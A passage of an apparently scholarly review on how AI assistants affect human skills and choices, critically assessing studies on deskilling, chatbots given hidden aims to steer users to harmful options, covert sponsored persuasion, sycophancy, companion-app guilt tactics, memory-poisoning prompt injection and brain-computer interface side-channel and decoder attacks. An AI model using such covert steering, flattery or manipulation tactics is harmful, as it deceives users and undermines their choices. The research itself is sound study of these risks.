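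*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes. Participants solved problems with or without a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
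|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions, 305 people | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, 585 people | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading, 168 people | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a test they took beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

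Most of the harm in the second experiment was among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among people who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the randomly assigned groups, although the two kinds of user had done about equally well beforehand. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar association with logic puzzles, where people who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

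Giving up early may leave people more open to manipulation than being bad at fractions does, because comparing sources takes patience. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and didn't pay them for correct answers, so it is unclear whether people would also give up a week later on a question about their own medicines.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more when they could use AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They spent about as long on the task as the other students, but more of that time reading and searching and less of it writing.

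Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with AI, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% as having it do the work for them. So few may have handed over the whole task because the students knew they would be tested and that their pay depended on the test. The 9% handed in better essays than students without AI in the first session, but had lost that advantage when they wrote unaided a week later.

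Longer-term evidence is less encouraging, but it doesn't come from experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform and found that students spent less time on maths problems, and learned less from them, after ChatGPT appeared. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months and estimated that their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI. Students who take up AI early may differ from those who don't in ways that such estimates miss.

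### A month of checking news with AI

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) tested the ability to tell real news from fake, which protects people from being misled far more than skill at fractions or colonoscopy does. They showed people headlines with pictures, half real and half made with AI, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to persuade them of the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged four new items without the chatbot.

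| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the AI, compared with week 0 | – | +3.4 | −6.8 |
| With the AI, compared with just before | +22.4 | +15.3 | +26.1 |
| New items after using the AI, compared with week 0 | – | about −8 | −15.3 |

(The −8 comes from a straight line that the researchers fitted to all three sessions.)

The chatbot clearly helped people while they had it. But by week 4, they were 15.3 points less accurate on new items straight after using it than at the same stage in week 0. The fall was almost entirely in spotting fakes, where accuracy dropped by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed, so people had lost sensitivity and not just become more lenient.

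It is less clear whether people lost a skill permanently. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the 15-point fall as a decline from before the study began, but both scores it compares came after people had used the chatbot. Scores at the start of each session are a better guide to lasting ability. These were 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no decline. Rani and colleagues think people partly recovered between sessions, and that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least some of the fall. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy results could fit the same pattern.

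The study was also small. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67. No group took the same tests without AI, and people in such a group might also have done worse by the third session because they were bored. The researchers spread 49 news items across the sessions, so the later fakes may have been harder to spot. *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment by the same team, in which 80 people went from about 60% accuracy to 90% with AI, then back to 60% on new items. The improvement didn't carry over to new items, but their accuracy didn't fall below its starting level.

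Participants also described how they had used the chatbot. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 (27%) as "progressive learners", who were sceptical at first but later said the AI had taught them to spot fakes. Average accuracy fell across the sample, which suggests that some of them were mistaken, but the average can't show whether these 18 got worse. Another 14 (21%) were "dependency developers", who moved from relying on themselves to letting the AI do the checking. One of them admitted they had been "fairly passive". The categories are rather loose, since the researchers also quote this person as an example of "growing skeptics", a group that became more critical of the AI.

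Participants had some reason to become passive. The researchers had removed every item that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so people who came to trust it more were learning that it was reliable. The deception came from fakes made elsewhere, not from the chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether users would have become worse at noticing when the chatbot itself gave them false information meant to mislead them.

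### When forgetting a skill costs nothing

People have no reason to keep every skill that a tool can replace. If AI finds more cancers than a doctor working alone, patients may be better off even if the doctor gets worse without it. Allan Tucker, another expert the Science Media Centre consulted, sums up this view as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The Polish figures don't support this view very well, since the doctors found no more adenomas with AI than before. Catherine Menon points out in the same collection that a cyber-attack could also leave doctors without the tool they depend on.

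AI can also teach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 968-person trial in which participants practised responding with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts. They improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI for a work task did no worse when answering follow-up questions without it, and those with less education did slightly better. The questions were about the task they had just finished, so this is weak evidence of a lasting skill.

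Earlier technologies have had mixed effects on people's abilities. Some skills recover once people stop using a tool, but Rani and colleagues cite research linking habitual use of satellite navigation to lasting problems with spatial memory. Trattner reports that airline pilots who rarely practise navigating and recalling procedures get worse at them. The Google effect changes what people remember but doesn't by itself make them worse at judging what they find. Most adults with calculators can forget long division without much harm, although Liu and colleagues argue that children still need to understand arithmetic before they can learn algebra.

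These comparisons are only partly reassuring about manipulation. Nobody profits from making a calculator give 54 for 7 × 8, and anyone can check the answer on another calculator. But if the teacher can no longer compare two care agencies herself, she also lacks the skill she would need to notice that the assistant's comparison was slanted.

### What a long-term study would have to measure

Trattner proposes an experiment to separate lasting effects from temporary ones. It would randomly assign people to four groups. The first would get an AI's verdict on each claim straight away, and the second would see the evidence and judge the claim before getting the AI's verdict. The third would practise checking claims without AI, and the fourth would do something unrelated. A week or two later, everyone would judge new claims without AI.

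The meaning of the results depends heavily on the comparison group. In Trattner's made-up example, people who practised with AI later get 70% of new claims right, as do people who practised without it, while those who didn't practise get 60%. The people who practised with AI have then learned something, but no more than they would have learned alone. If the AI also raises accuracy by 20 points whenever it is available, that gain measures how useful the tool is, and someone could get it without having lost any skill.

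To study manipulation, researchers would need to run such an experiment for months and have the assistant sometimes give false or slanted answers that served someone else's interests. Trattner points out that an assistant that is always correct can't show whether people rely appropriately on a fallible one. Researchers would also have to rotate the claims between sessions, so that harder claims didn't look like declining skill, and follow up with people who dropped out. To find out whether the people who had relied on AI had lost the skill or only stopped using it, they could end by letting half of each group decide what to check and requiring the other half to check everything.

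## Steering choices and goals through an assistant

An assistant can influence what its user chooses without weakening her judgement or telling her anything false, because it affects which options she considers. Suppose the retired teacher has a granddaughter, Mina, who is 18 and would consider about 20 careers, but is keenest on nursing. Several times a week she asks an assistant about courses, pay and working hours. A college that trains accountants has paid the company behind the assistant to favour accountancy. The assistant still answers every question correctly, but it mentions the other careers a little less often, and each month Mina stops considering a tenth of the careers she had left. By the end of a year she has stopped considering nursing, though she couldn't say when, and she has 0.9¹², or 28%, of the original careers left, which is between five and six.

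### Choices, preferences and goals

How serious this is depends on what has changed in Mina. If she applies for accountancy only because the assistant left her thinking the nursing deadline had passed, it has steered a single choice. She still prefers nursing, and would apply if a friend told her the real date. If she now likes accountancy better, and would choose it again next year knowing all the facts, the assistant has shifted a preference. Even then, her goals may not have changed. She may still want above all to help sick people, and think she can do that by running a hospital's accounts.

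An assistant could change Mina at a deeper level by changing her desires about her own desires, which Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* calls second-order desires. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt thinks it especially important which desires a person wants to act on. Mina might feel the pull of an accountant's salary and wish that she cared less about money. If a year of conversations leaves her happy to care about money, the assistant has changed what she wants to want, and she has lost the standard by which she would have criticised the change.

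Frankfurt holds that a person whose desires and second-order desires agree can act freely, however she came to have them. A thorough enough manipulator could therefore leave Mina free, which many philosophers find hard to accept. John Christman instead asks whether she would have resisted the way her desire developed if she had paid attention to it. Mina might well have resisted if she had known about the college's payment. She probably wouldn't have resisted a good maths teacher who made her enthusiastic about accounts, so influencing a young person's goals doesn't always fail this test.

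The narrowing of Mina's options also resembles what Jon Elster calls adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. People likewise stop wanting things they think they can't have, often without noticing. But the grapes really were out of reach, whereas the nursing courses are still open to Mina. The assistant is hostile scaffolding that has made them less visible. Someone could test what has happened by giving her the full list of 20 careers and plenty of time to look through it. If her interest in nursing came back, the assistant had mostly narrowed what she considered. If it didn't, her preference has probably changed, though the cause may be something other than the assistant's steering, such as learning that nurses work night shifts.

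A researcher can observe a single choice in an hour, and nearly all experiments so far have done only that. Detecting a changed preference would require offering people further choices later, away from the assistant. Detecting changed goals would require following people for months or years and asking both what they want and what they wish they cared about.

### Experiments on steering a choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three made-up decisions each. Some got financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and others got emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. One harmful tracker, for example, was suspiciously cheap and available only by pre-order, and another needed a subscription that would eventually exceed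 the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a GPT-4o assistant, and rated them again.

The researchers told one group's assistant to be helpful. The second group's assistant had a hidden aim of earning points, 100 for steering the person to a particular harmful option and 50 for either of the other two. The third group's assistant had the same aim and a list of manipulative tactics, such as flattery and false urgency. The table shows how often people's favourite option changed for the worse or for the better.

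| Assistant | Financial: worse | Financial: better | Emotional: worse | Emotional: better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The hidden aim raised the rate of harmful changes by roughly 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision, and the list of tactics had no measurable further effect. The first figure in each pair makes the results look slightly worse than they were, because Sabour and colleagues also counted people who switched from one harmful option to another. Few participants mentioned suspecting a motive. In the financial decisions, 13% did with the second assistant and 29% with the third. In the emotional decisions, no more than 10% did with either.

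Sabour and colleagues warn that artificial scenarios may not capture real decisions and that people's ratings might not match what they would do. Participants' choices had no real financial or social consequences. Participants were also judging what would suit an imaginary person whose needs the researchers had written down. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant can distort such a judgement, but provides little evidence about what people want for themselves. It gives weak support at best to the idea that trust makes people easier to steer. People who trusted AI more did slightly worse in the financial decisions, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and there was no sign of a link in the emotional ones.

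Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation studies at Google DeepMind came closer to real stakes by letting participants put some of their own bonus behind their final choice. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how many of the participants who started on the opposite side switched to the one the model or the cards supported. It also shows how many put up money.

| Subject and outcome | Model told to use manipulative tactics | Model with a hidden goal only | Information cards |
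|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: crossed over | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: put up money | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Public policy: crossed over | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Public policy: put up money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Health: crossed over | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: put up money | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The difference in money was statistically significant only in finance, so people changed their answers much more readily than they changed what they did with their bonus. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading. The effect could be larger if a manipulative adviser were compared with an honest one.

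In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The last column shows the average score for how well people could name the promoted books afterwards. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

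| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Could name the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Picking at random would have given 20%, so putting sponsored books first had little effect and persuasion had a large one. The labels seem to have been a weak defence. The fall of 5.7 points was not statistically significant, though the margin of error includes a fall of about 12. The last two groups took part a few weeks after the others, which makes comparisons with them less reliable.

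The chatbots succeeded most often when they made the other books sound less appealing, either by adding caveats or by describing them briefly and flatly. The teacher's assistant did much the same when it dwelt on one care agency's bad inspection. The models chose these tactics during each conversation, so the association doesn't prove that the tactics caused the success.

Participants could then keep the book or take $1. About a third of each group kept it, and Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had produced "genuine conviction". That seems too strong, since most people in every group took the dollar. The sponsored books were also chosen at random from those that matched the reader's request, so people who followed the chatbot gave up little. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in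 the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

An assistant can also affect what people buy even when nobody is trying to sell anything. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models on summarising 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. The models changed the overall tone of 14.5% to 34.5% of the reviews. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 70 people then read either original reviews or summaries. With positive reviews, 83.7% of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52.3% of those who read the originals. These figures measure stated intentions, not purchases. The cause is also unclear, because the models' most common change to the Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral.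 Perhaps a summary leaves out the small complaints that put buyers off.

### Who is in a position to steer

The company that provides an assistant has the most access, because it trains the model and writes the hidden instructions. It may want to earn money, keep people talking or promote its owner's politics. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. Users noticed because the change was so clumsy, but they would have had much more trouble noticing an instruction to describe one political party a little more warmly.

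Advertisers get access by buying it from the provider. Salvi and colleagues point out that companies began experimenting with sponsored content after calling advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Google has placed advertisements in its AI search summaries since 2024. OpenAI began showing them in ChatGPT in early 2026, and promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising.

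The book experiment suggests that OpenAI's promise matters a great deal if the company keeps it. Sponsored books gained very little from a better position but far more when payment affected what the chatbot said about them. However, users can't tell from an answer whether someone paid for its wording.

A government can make rules for providers in its territory, usually to protect itself from criticism. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular abroad in January 2025, journalists found that it wouldn't discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Users can at least see from a refusal like that that something is missing. Governments can also publish material for assistants to find, which requires no power over the provider.

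Intruders have to find a way into an assistant, and most want money or data. The clearest example of such an intrusion is Johann Rehberger's demonstration that an attacker could use an email or web page to plant false memories in ChatGPT, although he was a researcher and harmed nobody. Intruders are better able to target a particular person than anyone else who might steer an assistant, but they are the least able to reach millions of people.

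Training can also make a model steer people without anyone deciding that it should. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users, and said that an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in ratings of Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions.

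Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the program that scores answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgement, had Claude write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked at random. So this part of the training neither pushed Claude towards such answers nor steered it away from them.

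### Assistants that buy, write and watch

When the teacher buys a kettle herself, she sees other kettles, notices the price and decides to pay. The readers in the book experiment could still do all of this. If a personal agent buys the kettle for her, a manipulator doesn't have to persuade her of anything, and her judgement about kettles can't protect her because she never uses it. The four-step argument assumed that she would accept planted content, but with an agent, she only has to leave the order uncancelled. If an agent paid $4 too much on each of 60 small purchases a year, she would lose $240, and no single receipt would look odd enough to check.

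If the agent asks for her approval, she gets one of these moments back. She can see that the kettle costs $45 and say no. She still won't see the $41 kettle that the agent passed over, and if she gets ten such requests a day, she may approve them without reading them.

Sellers can also target the agent. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reviews evidence that models are more likely to choose products described as "best-selling" or "most popular", and raises the concern that deceptive descriptions could manipulate agents. A seller could do this without access to the teacher's account or to the company behind the agent, even with a description the teacher herself might have dismissed.

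Messages raise a different problem, because another person reads them and reacts. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them through, usually to partners, former partners or relatives, and often regretted it at once. Some of them said "It wasn't me". Several had damaged a relationship or been blocked. All of them had the chance to read the message before sending it. An agent that sends messages on its own removes that chance, and the teacher may find out what it wrote only from the reply.

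Wearable assistants could steer people before they have decided to do anything. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, compares the danger to a thermostat, which measures a room's temperature, turns the heating on or off, and repeats this until the room reaches the target. An assistant in glasses could try to influence the wearer, read her reaction from her voice, gaze or pulse, adjust its approach and try again. In Rosenberg's example, a man in a coffee house overhears a couple, generated by his glasses, praising their new car. Whenever he looks interested in the engine, they talk more about it.

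Rosenberg also argues that the two sides are badly mismatched, because the system can read the man's face, while a simulated person's face shows only what the system makes it show. One company could also run many characters and learn about him from each, while he thinks he is meeting strangers. People normally judge a speaker by such signs of character and motive, so without reliable ones they would lose much of what their vigilance depends on.

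Rosenberg argues that such devices could do this but reports no experiment. The comparison with a thermostat probably makes it sound too easy. Heating reliably warms a room, but a sales pitch usually fails, and one person reacts to too few pitches for a system to learn much. Suppose one tactic sells a car to 3% of people and another to 4%. By a standard rule of thumb, telling them apart takes about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/δ² attempts with each tactic, or about 5,400, where *p* is the average success rate and δ is the difference. One customer would never hear that many pitches, but a company with millions of users could collect that many reactions in a day. Glances and smiles would give the system quicker feedback if it could tell interest from politeness. The loop may therefore work better on a population than on an individual.

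### Emotional reliance and handed-over judgements

Some people depend on an assistant for company as well as information, which gives whoever controls it another means of influence. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported that companion apps answered more than a third of the farewells they studied with tactics such as making the user feel guilty, sounding needy or hinting at an untold secret. In their experiments such replies kept people chatting for longer, mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. In Frankfurt's terms, these people were acting on a desire they may not have wanted to have. The researchers showed an effect on the next few minutes, but didn't show that anyone's attachment grew.

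In the best-known trial of longer use, reported in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. People who spent more time with it ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they saw less of other people. But participants chose how long to spend, so someone whose month was going badly might have both talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier. There was also no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether using one at all made people lonelier. The researchers didn't test whether the dependent users were easier to influence.

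Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use on a far larger scale. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for situations in which a user might come to believe something false, make a value judgement that wasn't really her own, or act against her values. By values they meant deep principles that guide a person in many situations, rather than passing preferences.

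Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 of these a day. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and fewer than 1% of those about software.

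People who handed over value judgements typically asked whether they had been in the wrong or whether a partner was treating them badly. Claude had heard only one side of the story, but it sometimes called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or said that the user must leave, without asking what the user wanted from the relationship. Users seldom argued with these verdicts.

These figures mostly describe a risk. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that the user had acted against their own values. They found no case where a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own. They think the true numbers are higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot, and people who have lost sight of their values may not know it.

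People who seemed unable to manage without Claude were more likely to be in these risky conversations and to show signs of real harm, as we would expect if the argument about integration is right. But the same model judged both dependence and harm from the same transcript, so a long, distressed conversation could easily have scored highly on both. People in a crisis may also lean on an assistant and make bad decisions for the same reason. When Sharma and colleagues compared the model's ratings with human ones, over 95% were within one step on a four-step scale, but the model could still have rated a mild case as moderate. The data come from one product, and two of the four authors worked for the company that makes it.

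### The evidence on lasting goals

There is almost no evidence on whether assistants permanently change people's goals. The experiments on money, supplements and books measured a choice or a rating within minutes. Fang's trial lasted a month but measured loneliness and dependence rather than goals. Sharma and colleagues couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next. The closest evidence comes from Hackenburg's team, who found that well under half of a chatbot's effect on political opinions remained after a month. But people can change their minds about a policy without changing their goals.

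This gap in the research doesn't show that people's goals are safe. To find an effect like the one on Mina, a researcher would need a record of what she wanted, and wished to want, before she started using the assistant. The researcher would also need to compare her with similar people who used an honest assistant, because most 18-year-olds change their minds about careers anyway. Asking Mina at the end of the year whether anyone had steered her wouldn't be enough, because if the steering had worked, she would probably explain her choice by saying that she had always been good with numbers.

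## Reading, decoding and altering brain activity through brain-computer interfaces

An AI assistant can steer its user only through words, pictures and options that she perceives. Someone with access to her brain-computer interface (BCI) might learn private facts from her brain activity, change the words that software decodes from it or, with some devices, change the activity itself.

### The devices in use in late 2026

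Most implants that engineers call BCIs only record brain activity. Their electrodes may penetrate the cortex (the brain's outer layer), lie on its surface or sit in a vein. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, treats stimulation as an additional exposure to risk. Chu reports in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* that in March 2026 China cleared an implant from Neuracle, the first invasive BCI approved for clinical use anywhere. The implant uses brain signals to control an air-powered glove that lets people with a spinal cord injury in the neck grasp things.

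About 120 people in China have had a BCI implant for more than a month, and doctors have written 12 commercial prescriptions for Neuracle's implant, according to a Chinese trade report, 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). Neuralink has had more than 30 participants. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let it start a pivotal trial, which could later support an application to sell the implant, but the device remains investigational, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Synchron, which places its electrodes in a vein, had reached 10 people by November 2025. These figures add up to about 160 people, not counting university trials. Growth has been fast, since Blackrock Neurotech's *The state of clinical trials of implantable brain–computer interfaces* gives a total of 67 from 1998 to 2023.

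Devices that stimulate the brain are far more common. A deep brain stimulator sends electrical pulses through thin wires to structures well below the cortex, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. Engineers don't usually call it a BCI, although it fits the broad definition. The stimulator counts in the table are rough and come from BCI Intel, a website that doesn't name its authors.

| Device | Records | Stimulates | People who have had one |
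|---|---|---|---|
| Implants for speech or movement | Yes | Rarely | At least 160 |
| Implants that detect and interrupt seizures | Yes | Yes | More than 8,000 |
| Deep brain stimulators | Some newer models | Yes | About 200,000 |
| EEG headsets | Yes | No | Unknown |

Some new devices both read and alter brain activity. In *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, Alexander describes a stroke patient whose CorTec implant stimulated his brain to help him recover movement and also let him control a computer. Live in the Future also lists stimulating implants for depression and blindness that have reached or are about to enter human trials.

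### What brain signals give away

The best-studied way to extract private facts from brain signals uses a response called the P300. When a person sees something that stands out to her among things that don't, such as her own name in a list of strangers' names, the voltage at her scalp rises and peaks about 300 milliseconds later. An observer can show her several possibilities and see which one produces the largest response, but the response doesn't otherwise reveal what she is thinking, so he can learn only the answers to questions he thinks to ask.

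Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012), in *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tested such an attack on 28 students using a gaming headset that cost a few hundred dollars. They imagined an attacker who had written an app for the headset. At the time, such apps could read the raw signal and control what appeared on the screen, so the attacker wouldn't have had to break into anything.

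In one test, each student memorised a made-up PIN and then watched the digits from 0 to 9 flash up in random order, 16 times each, over about 90 seconds. Software scored how closely each brain response resembled a P300 and ranked the digits by their total scores. Its first guess at the first digit of the PIN was right for about 20% of students, compared with 10% by chance. With other pictures or words on the screen, it correctly guessed where about 30% of students lived and the birth month of almost 60%.

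Martinovic and colleagues expressed the gain as a fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If *p*ₖ is the chance that the right answer is the software's *k*th guess, the entropy in bits is

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

The entropy of twelve equally likely months is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits. The best method cut this by 43%, to about 2.04 bits, equivalent to choosing among roughly four months. Across the tests, that method reduced entropy by about 15% to 40%. A 15% cut would narrow ten equally likely digits to the equivalent of seven.

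A whole PIN is much harder to get. If the software had a 20% chance of guessing each of four digits and its errors were independent, its first guess at the PIN would be right one time in 625, which is 16 times better than chance but still poor. Lange, Massart and colleagues (2018) confirmed in *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* that an attacker could probably recover part of a PIN but would have difficulty recovering all of it.

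The students also made the task easier than a real victim would. They sat still and followed instructions, and in the location test they counted how often their own area lit up. The researchers first tried to identify students' banks by showing logos, but this failed because the students recognised every logo. They then switched to pictures of bank cards and cash machines, which were more likely to be familiar only to a bank's own customers.

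A user might also wonder why a game was showing her pictures of cash machines. Mario Frank and colleagues, including several members of the original team, later addressed this by showing pictures for only 13.3 milliseconds, which is usually too short for people to notice them consciously. They presented evidence that the method was feasible, though the attacker still needs suitable pictures and a good enough signal.

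Implants can reveal more than headsets. In 2025 Erin Kunz and colleagues reported decoding, with up to 74% accuracy, words that four people with implants only imagined saying. They also tested a safeguard in which the decoder ignored imagined speech until the user thought of a password.

None of this changes what the user believes, but it can help someone choose whom to deceive and how. Suppose a fraudster phones people pretending to be from their bank, and fools 5% of those whose bank he names correctly and nobody else. If he guesses among ten equally common banks, he fools 5 of every 1,000 people he calls. If a headset doubles his chance of naming the right bank, he fools 10. The headset increases people's exposure to manipulation without making them more susceptible to it.

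However, a manipulator has easier ways to get information than reading brain signals. The retired teacher has probably typed the name of her bank into her assistant. Knowing more about a person may not help much in persuading them either, since personal details made Hackenburg's chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Brain signals would be more useful to a manipulator if they revealed something she had never written down, such as how she reacts to a sales pitch as she hears it.

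### Making a decoder spell the wrong words

Some people who can't speak or move type using a brain response called the P300. The user looks at a letter in a grid while the rows and columns flash in turn. The response is strongest when the row or column containing that letter flashes, and the software picks the letter where the two cross. In the version that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, each letter took 31.5 seconds.

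Researchers added a small disturbance to recorded brain signals, timed to make a brain-computer interface speller mistake ordinary responses for P300s, the responses it uses to identify the character a user is looking at. On average, the speller then produced the researchers' chosen character more than 90% of the time, regardless of where the user had been looking. The disturbance had less than a hundredth of the signal's power, and people could barely see it when they compared the original and altered traces. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the speller was not just sensitive to noise in general.

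A second kind of speller identifies a letter by the rate at which it flickers. The attack on this speller succeeded 70–100% of the time for six of the eight people whose recordings Zhang and colleagues used, and less often for the other two. The researchers worked with existing recordings, not people who were typing at the time. Their method also needed earlier recordings from the same user or system, and the P300 attack required precise timing. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) has since reported a decoder that stayed more accurate under attack than three established ones.

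A user who sees the wrong letters appear will know that something has gone wrong, but this attack could still deceive everyone else about what she meant. If she has no other way to communicate, she can't tell them that the words aren't hers. If she gives up trying, her doctors may conclude that she can no longer communicate.

An attacker who could also change what appeared on her screen might keep her from noticing. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) warns that attacks on several parts of a system at once may be more powerful or harder to detect. Connecting more devices also gives intruders more places to attack. Shryock (2026) reports in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* that users of the company's experimental implant may now connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate FDA approval for each one.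 For people who depend on the implant to communicate, being able to use their own devices is probably worth some added risk.

### Whose words a speech decoder produces

People now use the most advanced speech implants at home, not just in the laboratory. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes a study of Casey Harrell, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Four sets of electrodes record activity in his brain as he tries to speak. According to Particle News, he used the system at home for about 3,800 hours and produced about 183,000 sentences, averaging 56 words a minute. More than 99% of words were correct in controlled tests, and he rated 92% of sentences as mostly correct, which would leave roughly 15,000 that were not if that rate applied to everything he said.

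Software first turns the brain signals into probabilities for phonemes, the units of sound that make up words. Many speech decoders then use a language model to work out which sentence those sounds most likely form. In a common approach, the software looks for the sentence *W* with the highest value of

log P(signals | *W*) + λ log P(*W*)

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the brain signals. P(*W*) is the probability the language model assigns to the sentence without using those signals, and λ sets how much weight this gets. A better language model can therefore reduce errors without any change in the brain recordings. In a 2023 study by Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford, an improved model lowered the share of wrong words from 23.8% to 17.4% when the researchers decoded the same signals again.

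The language model can also override the user. Suppose the teacher tries to say "I can't manage at home", and her signals fit "can't" twice as well as "can". If the language model gives the sentence with "can" five times the probability, and λ is 1, the odds favour "can" by five to two. Her doctor then hears a fluent sentence that means the opposite of what she intended. Someone who controlled the language model could deliberately cause such errors by making some sentences more likely. This would work most often when her signals were weak or ambiguous.

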